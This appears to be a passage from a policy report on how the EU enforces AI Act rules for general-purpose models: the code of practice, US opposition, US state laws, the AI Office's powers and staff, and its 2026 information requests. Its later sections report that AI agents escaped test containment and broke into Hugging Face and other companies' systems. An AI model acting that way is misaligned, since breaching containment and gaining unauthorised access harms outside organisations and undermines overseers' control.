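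The Commission estimated that its changes to the AI Act could save €297 million to €433 million, less than a tenth of its highest estimate for the whole package of digital laws. These figures are for the original proposal, which legislators changed considerably.

The letter's signatories had also feared that a delay would be used to weaken the Act, and they were partly right. The amending law exempts machinery from most of the Act's high-risk rules and narrows the definition of a safety component. AI in a regulated product no longer counts as a safety component if it only assists users or improves performance and its failure would not endanger anyone.

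But legislators refused some of the Commission's cuts. The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to ensure that their staff understand AI, and to let providers leave a system in a sensitive field unregistered if they had concluded that it was not high-risk. Legislators kept both duties in a milder form. Companies must now support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee a particular level, and providers must still register such systems but supply less information.

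### Further simplification

The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, which high-risk requirements it will limit for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection. The Commission will do this by delegated act, so Parliament and the Council can object but do not have to negotiate a new law. How much this weakens the rules will depend on how strictly the Commission judges equal protection. It cannot use this power to change the duties on general-purpose models.

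Other parts of the simplification programme were still under way when Parliament approved the Omnibus in June. One proposal would amend the EU's laws on data use and data protection, which matter to developers who train models on large amounts of data about people. The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus also refers to a "Digital Fitness Check", a wider review of EU digital law. Companies that still want lighter duties for models could use that review to ask for them.

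Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act again to extend the August 2027 deadline for old models. Without an extension, a company that wants more time could withdraw its model from the EU market.

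## How did the reversal of US policy affect the code?

The US government changed course on AI safety while the chairs were writing the code. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later ordered a new AI plan. In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that fear had driven almost all of the previous administration's decisions on AI. On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the world needed a regime "that fosters AI technology rather than strangles it" (quoted by Chatham House). The chairs published their third draft a month later.

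### The letter of April 2025

The administration publicly attacked the EU's laws on social media and digital competition, but it first objected to the code in private. In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments about the third draft. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) revealed the letter in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* on 25 April, a week before the legal deadline for the code, and reported that the US government did not want the code adopted in its current form. Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli reported in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* that the letter also criticised the AI Act as a whole and offered EU officials access to American technology experts.

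Accounts differ on how much the Americans wanted. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* described their letter as a demand to withdraw the code. Haeck (2025), in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*, quotes milder passages, which say that the draft had "flaws", that several of its elements were "not found in the AI Act", and that it should change "to better enable AI innovation". Haeck's account is safer to rely on because his newspaper, Politico, had obtained the letter. In the passages he quotes, the Americans ask for changes to the code rather than its withdrawal, but asking for changes so close to the deadline in effect meant asking for delay too.

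The Commission missed the deadline, but that is weak evidence that the letter worked. An AI Office official attributed the delay to participants' requests for more time to comment (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). CCIA told Haeck that the drafters had lost months on proposals outside the Act's agreed scope. The timetable was already slipping before April, since the third draft came out about three weeks late.

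The letter's influence on the text is just as hard to find. The final code has fewer commitments than the third draft and one fewer copyright measure. These cuts suited the US government, but they also suited Google, Meta and their lobby groups, whose complaints the letter largely repeated, so nobody outside the drafting can say which of them persuaded the chairs. The chairs did not give way on two important points. They kept outside evaluation as the default, although the Act does not spell it out, and they required companies to search for risks to fundamental rights.

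The weakening of the code that most alarmed European legislators came before the letter. In March, just after discrimination was removed from the compulsory list of risks, Fortune reported that the Act's negotiators feared the Commission was giving in to American companies and the Trump administration. If the administration influenced that change, it probably did so through the general political climate or the companies' lobbying.

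GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* suggested that the change in US policy may also have influenced the Commission's decision to withdraw its planned AI Liability Directive, which it had just announced. The directive would have made it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI systems. Vance's speech can't explain the withdrawal, because the Commission announced it in a work programme dated the same day. Earlier American criticism and the European campaign for simpler rules could both have contributed.

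### "Over the barrel of a gun"

The administration complained again when companies began to sign. Kratsios said on 30 July 2025 that the EU had American companies "over the barrel of a gun", because the AI Act would "come after" those that refused the code. He called this unfortunate but did not ask the Commission for anything specific. *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that a former EU policymaker strongly rejected his account. The Commission confirmed the code on 1 August.

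Kratsios was right that the code was not entirely voluntary, since a company that refused to sign could expect more questions from the AI Office. But he was wrong to suggest that companies had to sign it to sell in the European market. Meta refused and could still sell its models there.

He also objected to the whole design of the European rules. He said the United States should regulate AI sector by sector, so that the agency that already approves medical devices also handles AI that diagnoses disease. This approach works well for products with one clear use, but less well for a general-purpose model that could help someone design a pathogen or break into a power grid, because no single sector's regulator is responsible for the model itself.

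Kratsios said that the federal government had an important responsibility to evaluate models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that its national laboratories had the experts to do it. He objected to letting these risks dominate AI policy, as he thought they had under Biden. The two governments therefore agreed that someone should run many of the tests in the safety chapter, but disagreed about whether the law should require developers to run them and show a regulator the results.

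### Tariffs and digital rules

The US government had more leverage in trade talks, where it could offer or withhold something the EU wanted. The two sides struck a trade deal in Scotland in July 2025, but their joint statement stalled in August. Bloomberg's *EU-US Trade Statement Held Up Over Digital Laws, FT Says* (2025) reported that the Americans wanted to keep concessions on the Digital Services Act possible. The Commission had called this unacceptable.

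Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the clearest offer in Brussels on 24 November 2025. He asked for a "balanced approach" to digital regulation in return for lower tariffs on steel and aluminium, according to the US Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Lutnick meets with EU Leaders in Brussels*. These tariffs were 50%. Teresa Ribera, the Commission vice-president responsible for competition, replied that the digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025)).

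But five days earlier, the Commission had proposed to postpone part of that rulebook in the AI Omnibus. The late standards for high-risk systems explain the proposal better than the tariffs do. A concession to the United States, which the timing might suggest, would probably have eased the duties on general-purpose models, since most of their leading developers are American. The proposal left those duties alone.

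US officials kept up the pressure in 2026. The US Trade Representative's annual report on foreign trade barriers listed the AI Act, as it had the year before, according to *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (St. Louis, 2026). St. Louis works for Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes using trade policy in this way. In April the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the US and EU were discussing the Digital Markets Act "really for the first time ever". *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, quotes him and sets out what the US government could do if the talks failed. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the government investigate foreign trade practices it considers unfair and respond with tariffs.

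By 21 July, American lawmakers were urging Trump to open a trade investigation into the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Two days later, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The next day, Trump announced that the United States would "immediately initiate a 301 Investigation" and that the EU would "pay a very big price" (Reuters, *Trump says US to launch EU probe over 'illegal' Google fine*). He wanted the EU to reverse its penalties and predicted a substantial tariff (Engadget, *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*).

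These demands came nine days before the Commission could start fining model developers, and the companies most exposed to those fines are also American. The demands did not concern the code or the duties on AI models, but an official deciding whether to fine OpenAI or Google under the AI Act would have to consider the possibility of a similar reaction.

The US government has since proposed a tariff on EU goods over manufacturing practices, not digital rules. Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) reported on 26 November that the Trade Representative wanted a 15% tariff under Section 301 because of such practices in 14 economies, including the EU. The public can comment until 5 January 2027. A Section 301 case takes months, as TTNews' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* pointed out in July, so one over digital rules could still follow.

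The Commission has not visibly slowed its work on AI models in response to the US reversal. It sent its first formal requests to providers in August, and in early December it was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic before possible formal investigations (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Imposing a fine will be a harder test of the Commission's resolve, because a fine provoked Trump in July.

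### Why American developers signed anyway

Almost all the large American companies signed the code despite their government's hostility. Kratsios said they did so because the EU has a big market and "our companies want to be able to access those markets". That explains why they comply with the AI Act, but not why they signed the code, since Meta wanted access to the same market and did not sign.

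Signing the code added little to what European law already required, which explains more about why companies signed. The US administration could not change that, because it had no power to exempt anyone from European law. It could only threaten to retaliate later, which is of little help to a company that needs to release a model next month.

A third explanation is that the companies never wanted a confrontation. The AI Office official who spoke to Kroet in May 2025 called American companies "very proactive" and saw no sign that they were pulling back because of the new administration. The official had an interest in sounding confident, but the signatures that summer support the statement.

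Concessions in the final text may also have helped to a limited extent. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, had called the draft code a "step in the wrong direction" in February 2025. Volpicelli and colleagues report that Google objected particularly to its provisions on copyright and third-party testing. The chairs later softened the copyright chapter but kept third-party testing as the default, and Google still signed.

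Meta is the only large developer whose behaviour fits the idea that American backing mattered. In February 2025 Meta's Joel Kaplan called the code "unworkable and infeasible" and said that the company would not sign it as it stood. He also said that the US administration was ready to "defend US technology and technology companies", and that Meta would make sure the administration understood its experience. Meta may have expected political protection if the Commission pursued it. But it disliked the rules in any case, and its rivals signed even though they had the same government behind them.

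### Stricter rules at home

While the federal government opposed such rules abroad, three American states wrote their own. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Some of the New York details below come from *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article by The Paypers, a financial news site.

| | Code and AI Act (models with systemic risk) | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
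|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models above 10^25 training operations, whatever their revenue, unless they rebut the presumption; others by designation | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| What they must publish | A summary of training content; summaries of the Framework and Model Report only where necessary | Their safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model | Their safety framework |
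| What goes to the regulator | The full Framework, Model Reports and incident reports | Incident reports, and summaries of risk assessments for models used inside the company | Registration and incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | Outside evaluation of models by default, but no audit of the company | Not required | Not required |
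| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027, but from 2028 it requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. No other state requires this, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Outside evaluators under the EU code test a model for a particular danger, while an auditor can also check whether the company followed its own safety policy. SaferAI's low scores for internal audit suggest that this kind of check is missing.

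California's SB 53 requires more public disclosure than the EU does, because large developers must publish the framework itself, with limited redactions. The law also clearly covers models that a company uses only internally, and it protects employees who report dangers, whereas the code only suggests such protection.

The code allows ten days to report a death, much longer than New York's 72 hours, but only two days to report that a model has disrupted critical infrastructure. In California, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been harmed yet. The EU's categories, by contrast, all involve a harm or a security breach.

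In most other respects the EU asks for more. Its compute threshold is ten times lower, its regulator receives the company's full risk assessment, and the code has detailed rules on testing and security that the state laws lack. The gap in fines is enormous. For a developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion, the EU's upper limit would be:

3% × $20 billion = $600 million

That is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. A large developer could treat a $1 million fine as a minor expense, so the state laws depend more on publicity and the developer's fear of breaking a public promise.

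### Did the code shape American law and practice?

The similarities may be due to the "Brussels effect", in which other countries copy European rules or companies apply them worldwide because one global standard is cheaper than several. Chatham House predicted in August 2025 that the code would probably have a global impact, but it acknowledged that experts hotly debate how far this effect extends to AI.

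The timing of the state laws supports the sceptics. California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required large developers to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors every year and report incidents within 72 hours. The governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024, a day before the code's first plenary. Illinois's audits and New York's reporting deadline therefore had an American precedent before any draft of the code existed. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a month before the final code came out.

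The two efforts still had some contact. Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair of the code's first working group, was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which helped shape SB 53. He could have carried ideas in either direction. But his working group dealt with transparency and copyright, and his work on both documents does not show that any clause of SB 53 came from Europe.

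The similarities more likely come from a common source. Prović and her co-author point out that the G7's principles for advanced AI, the commitments companies made in Seoul and American guidance on risk management had already converged on ideas such as evaluating models and sharing information with governments. They conclude that the code was meant mainly to "formalise and add legal weight" to existing norms rather than to export new rules, with copyright as the main exception. Their conclusion is more credible because Prović works for the AI Office, which would have an obvious reason to claim more influence.

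The case for an effect on companies is stronger. TechTarget's *U.S. could feel effects of EU AI Act as companies comply* argues that the Act will affect American developers' models whatever the federal government does. If a company releases the same model everywhere, a test or stronger filter it adds for Europe also protects Americans. In *The Week in AI Governance*, the blogger thezvi wrote that signing the code considerably strengthened the companies' safety commitments, and he expected that even Anthropic would have to improve.

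Companies can limit this effect, as OpenAI did when it confined its promise on updating Model Reports to models covered by the AI Act. Developers can also release a model in the United States first and finish the European paperwork later. Because reports and deadlines are easy to confine to Europe, the practices most likely to spread are those built into the model or the company itself, such as training, security against insiders and tests during development.

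### The federal government after the incidents of 2026

The administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the administration's allies in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill. Kratsios argued that a patchwork of state laws would hurt small companies, which can't afford as many lawyers as large ones, but admitted that the executive could do little without Congress. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. New York still opened registration for developers under its AI law in late 2026.

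Attitudes in Congress shifted in July 2026, when an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that lawmakers soon proposed requiring developers to be able to suspend or shut down their models if severe risks arise. The code already requires signatories to plan for restricting or withdrawing a model whose risks become unacceptable.

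In October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on incidents and safeguards. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It is relying on its general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it can hold companies to what they told customers, but it has no equivalent of the code's list of risks to assess.

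The investigation weakens one of the administration's arguments, though it does not mean that the administration has accepted the European approach. The US government can hardly accuse the Commission of attacking American business for asking OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents that a US agency is also investigating.

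## What powers and staff does the EU have to enforce the rules?

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from a provider, test its models, order it to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine it. The AI Office does most of this work on the Commission's behalf. The Act arranges the powers roughly by severity, and the Commission can use some of them only after an earlier step.

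### From questions to orders

A case would normally begin with a request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask for the documents that a provider has to keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they write. The AI Office already receives signatories' Frameworks and Model Reports, so it would mostly use such requests to get the underlying evidence, such as raw test results.

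If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can also go straight to an evaluation when it is investigating a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the tests. It can demand access through an API (an interface that lets other software query the model) or other technical means, and ask for source code.

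The next step is to make the provider change something. The Act speaks of "requesting" measures, but they are orders in all but name because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores them. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three:

- steps to comply with Article 53 or with Article 54, which makes providers from outside the EU appoint a representative there;
- steps to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
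- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

Article 55, which sets out the systemic-risk duties, is missing from this list. If a provider protects its model's weights badly, the Commission can't directly order it to comply with the Act's cybersecurity duty. It can fine the provider for the breach, or evaluate the model and order safeguards if the results are worrying enough. On the wording alone, it could order a model's withdrawal in fewer formal steps than it would need to order a new filter, since withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would still expect good evidence for such a drastic order.

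A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments. Before it requests a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to competition cases in which companies offer remedies and avoid a formal finding that they broke the law. The matter ends quickly and without an admission, but the Commission can enforce the commitments and reopen the case if the provider breaks them.

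### How large a fine can be

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, withholds information, refuses access to a model or ignores a measure. The maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

3% × €500 million = €15 million

The percentage sets the maximum fine for companies above that turnover, and the fixed sum sets it for those below. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of it. For Alphabet, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. Using the previous year's turnover favours fast-growing companies. If a developer's turnover rises from €10 billion to €30 billion in a year, the most it can be fined in the second year is €300 million, or 1% of that year's turnover.

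Article 101, in the consolidated text that the European Commission publishes, sets one ceiling for every offence, including refusing to provide information or access. Christoph mistakenly reports a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for these refusals. The lower figures probably come from Article 99, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, where they apply to companies that give misleading information to national authorities or to the bodies that certify products. With a lower ceiling for refusals, a company hiding a serious breach might have found it cheaper to refuse the AI Office's requests.

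Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. It must also consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The company can then challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

### What the Commission can demand to see

The Act left the procedural details to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission adopted it on 20 July, and it entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

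Under its access rules, the Commission can ask for the model's weights, for access to the computers that run it, and for the means to inspect and alter its internal state during a conversation. It can demand every level of access that the company's own employees have, which is far more than Google gave the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It can also set a minimum connection speed so that a company can't obstruct the tests.

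The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests. The Future of Life Institute (2026) supported this rule in its comments on the draft, because a company that could watch the Commission's tests might adapt its model to them. The code gives outside evaluators similar protection.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens a formal case, based on a first look at the evidence. The Future of Life Institute called this power indispensable, since a faulty model can quickly harm the firms that build on it and their users. But the power could be challenged in court, because the articles of the Act on which the Commission based the regulation let it set out arrangements for evaluations and for cases that may end in fines, but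 do not mention emergency orders. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model.

Companies also have some protections. They get at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and their answer can be up to 50 pages long, plus evidence. Their outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's file without redactions. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted for a continuing breach from the day it ends. Each request for information restarts the five years, but the total can't exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

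### The Scientific Panel

On 1 June 2026, the Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* that it had appointed the panel's 60 members for two-year terms. The panel advises the AI Office and national authorities, for example on how to test models and which ones to place in the upper tier. It can also send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the upper tier, according to the Act as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*.

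The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members, to support an alert. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers or close the matter. The member in charge of a task can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider if a third of the panel, or 20 people, supports the request. The panel can't force the AI Office to act in either case, so its influence depends on how awkward it would be for officials to overrule 31 scientists and later turn out to be wrong.

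The panel's members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The European Commission's list of members includes four of the thirteen people who led the code's drafting: Bengio, Anderljung, Samwald and Castets-Renard. They know the text's aims better than almost anyone, though they may also be inclined to defend it. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people lost control of models. It also discussed how well people can still monitor models, and AI that helps to build its successors.

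Panel members may not work for a provider or hold any provider contract that could affect their independence. When the Commission hires experts to evaluate a model, it must check their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. However, Christoph points out that few independent evaluators are qualified to test the most advanced models, and that people usually gain that experience by working with the companies. The Commission will therefore often have to weigh experience against independence from the industry. For example, panel member Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic before its release.

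The AI Office has also appointed a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who is listed as a panel member too. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced his appointment along with three confidential channels for tips. One is for complaints about AI systems that the Office supervises, and another is for firms that build on someone else's model. The third is for whistleblowers, and the safety chapter's drafters had requested it.

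### A small office

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in late July 2026. The AI safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a slightly different count of 36 for the unit that evaluates models.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described the expansion as already under way. Soares is more precise, reporting that the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The safety team also has 38 people, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

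| | People |
|---|---|
| AI safety team, July 2026 | 38 |
| Safety and compliance teams together, July 2026 | 72 |
| Both teams plus all the proposed posts | 110 |
| Safety staff the code's drafters asked for | 100 |
| Supervisors of general-purpose models that Pour Demain recommends by 2030 | At least 160 |

If every new post went to the safety team, it would have 76 people, 24 short of the 100 the drafters wanted. The two teams plus the new posts would be 69% of the staff that the think tank Pour Demain recommends. Pour Demain's report, which Christoph cites, found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate for the work ahead.

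The small number of companies makes the task easier. If 5 to 15 providers have systemic-risk duties, as the drafters expected, the safety team has two to eight people per provider. The Commission can also hire outside experts for evaluations. But each provider may release several models a year, and every new Model Report can contain hundreds of pages of tests and arguments to check. The Omnibus has also made the Office responsible for many finished products, such as ChatGPT.

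The EU has far stronger legal powers than the UK's AI Security Institute but fewer people to test models. The institute said it had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot fine a company that refuses.

### Mythos, before the powers applied

In spring 2026, news about Mythos, an advanced model from Anthropic, raised the question of what the EU could do about a model that worried it. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how many officials worked on such models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules.

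In an answer reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen wrote that the AI Office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its safety unit, and that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She added that requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models would become mandatory in August.

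Until then, the Commission depended on what Anthropic chose to offer. The company offered to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office. Such an offer can be useful, but the company decides who gets access, when, and on what terms. The AI Office could now set those terms itself under Article 92. Its legal position would still be weaker with a model that a company had not released in the EU, since the Act may not cover such a model.

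### How quickly to use the powers

Just before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups sent an open letter to von der Leyen and Virkkunen. They urged the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risk, according to CERNAI, a research centre in Pavia whose director signed the letter. Bengio, Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament also signed. Soares quotes the signatories as urging the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve" and warning that the system's credibility depends on penalties "being used in appropriate circumstances".

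SaferAI was one of the organisations behind the letter. Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the Office to focus its few enforcers on the companies with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks. She also warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because there had been no visible "warning shot". This is a good argument for acting before an accident, since the first sign of an engineered pathogen could be an outbreak.

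The Commission prefers to start with talks. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it says the AI Office may use its formal powers if its technical compliance dialogues are not enough. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) finds it hard to predict how the Office will proceed. It notes that the European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights have called for strong enforcement.

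The AI Office has reasonable grounds to be patient with companies before opening formal cases. Companies tend to reveal more about a model's weaknesses when they do not expect the Office to use each admission against them. Informal talks can also get a filter fixed within weeks, while a formal case ties up staff the Office can barely spare. Testing methods are still unsettled, so a court might overturn a hasty fine, which would embarrass the Office and encourage other companies to resist.

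The weakness of this approach is that outsiders cannot tell whether the Office is being patient or doing nothing. Christoph warns that if the talks produce only vague assurances, companies will conclude that the Office does not want a confrontation. He suggests starting with requests for information to all signatories, asking each to show how it keeps its commitments. That would be a good compromise, because a routine request implies no wrongdoing and so need not spoil the talks, but the company must still give complete and accurate answers. The Office seems to have leaned this way. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, reported that the Office would probably begin with problems common to all providers, such as safety and security, and it sent its first formal requests that August. But Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported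 criticism in October of both the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it.

The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, which the Commission also enforces directly against the largest companies. Its duties for very large platforms began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, that December. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. Christoph argues that these early cases made platforms take the law more seriously, even though none led to a fine in the first year. He gives no figures to support this, and he notes that the team of officials involved was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition law.

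The first fine under that law came on 5 December 2025, when the Commission ordered X to pay €120 million, almost two years after opening the case. At the same pace, a case opened against a model developer in December 2026 would end in a fine in late 2028. By then the model would probably be obsolete. A fine could still deter the company from repeating the breach, but the Commission would need binding commitments or an emergency order to make the model safer while people were using it.

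## How has the EU enforced the rules since August 2026?

The Commission sought information from model developers in the first four months of its new powers. It sent them formal requests in late August. In the autumn it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, using software tools) had broken into other organisations' systems. By early December it was considering formal proceedings against both companies but had not opened any.

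### The August requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026. Virkkunen confirmed them that week in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the recipients but said they included some developers of the "most advanced" models. The AI Office wanted to know:

- how companies protect their models, digitally and physically, so that neither people nor AI can steal them;
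- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model once the public has it.

The code's safety chapter covers all three subjects. Companies' published policies had been vague about outside evaluation, and a formal request lets the AI Office find out what the companies actually do.

Virkkunen said that some providers had not received these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Separately, the AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with the copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions.

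*EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, a Reuters interview published by Dunya News, reports instead that more than 30 companies received questions about safety and security, and that the questions about copyright came later. Euractiv's account is more plausible because it appeared two days after the requests went out, and because the code's drafters had expected only 5 to 15 providers to have systemic-risk duties. The Reuters report also gives the maximum fine as 7% of turnover, but it is 3% for model providers.

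Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, adds that those with systemic-risk models got extra questions on Article 55. The AI Office titled the document "Simple request for information", which he thinks understates it. He says supervision was very cooperative before August, but concludes that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready and to have either signed the code or found another way to comply. The procedure is still fairly lenient. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request gets a second one, and risks a fine for not responding only if it ignores that too.

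### The incidents

Two disclosures had made enforcement more urgent by then. In July, OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had left their test environment and breached Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during its own tests. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google disclosed a similar case on 18 September, in which its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

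An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found problems in six, which belonged to three incidents. At that rate, about one run in 23,500, a developer that carried out a million such runs would expect about 43 to go wrong in this way. If the figures are right, a large developer can't treat an escape as too unlikely to foresee in a risk assessment.

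### Were the October requests new?

On 9 October, Virkkunen opened the Scientific Panel's special meeting on loss of control. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, she told the members that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. She said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

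That day she also named two recipients for the first time, telling the German news agency dpa that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) carried the interview on 9 October. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests.

Five days later, at a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". She listed security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of use, but named no companies. The August requests covered the same subjects, so on both 9 and 14 October she was most likely referring to those requests rather than new ones.

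A second round of requests followed. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November, states that since 9 October the panel had contributed questions to requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about "recent loss-of-control incidents", a description nobody had applied to the August requests. The companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed as a result.

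| Sent | Recipients | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | Developers of the most advanced models, apparently including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies | Security, outside evaluation, monitoring of use |
| Late August | More than 30 companies | Copyright and summaries of training data |
| After 9 October | OpenAI and Anthropic | Breaches of containment, effects in the EU, changes made since |

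Stanciuc dates the requests about the incidents to October, while Uuk's newsletter put them in November. Either date fits the Commission's notice.

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) connected the requests with the incidents. According to a summary of the article in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent the requests after finding that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient. This could refer to the August requests or the first of the new ones.

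### What the Commission has opened

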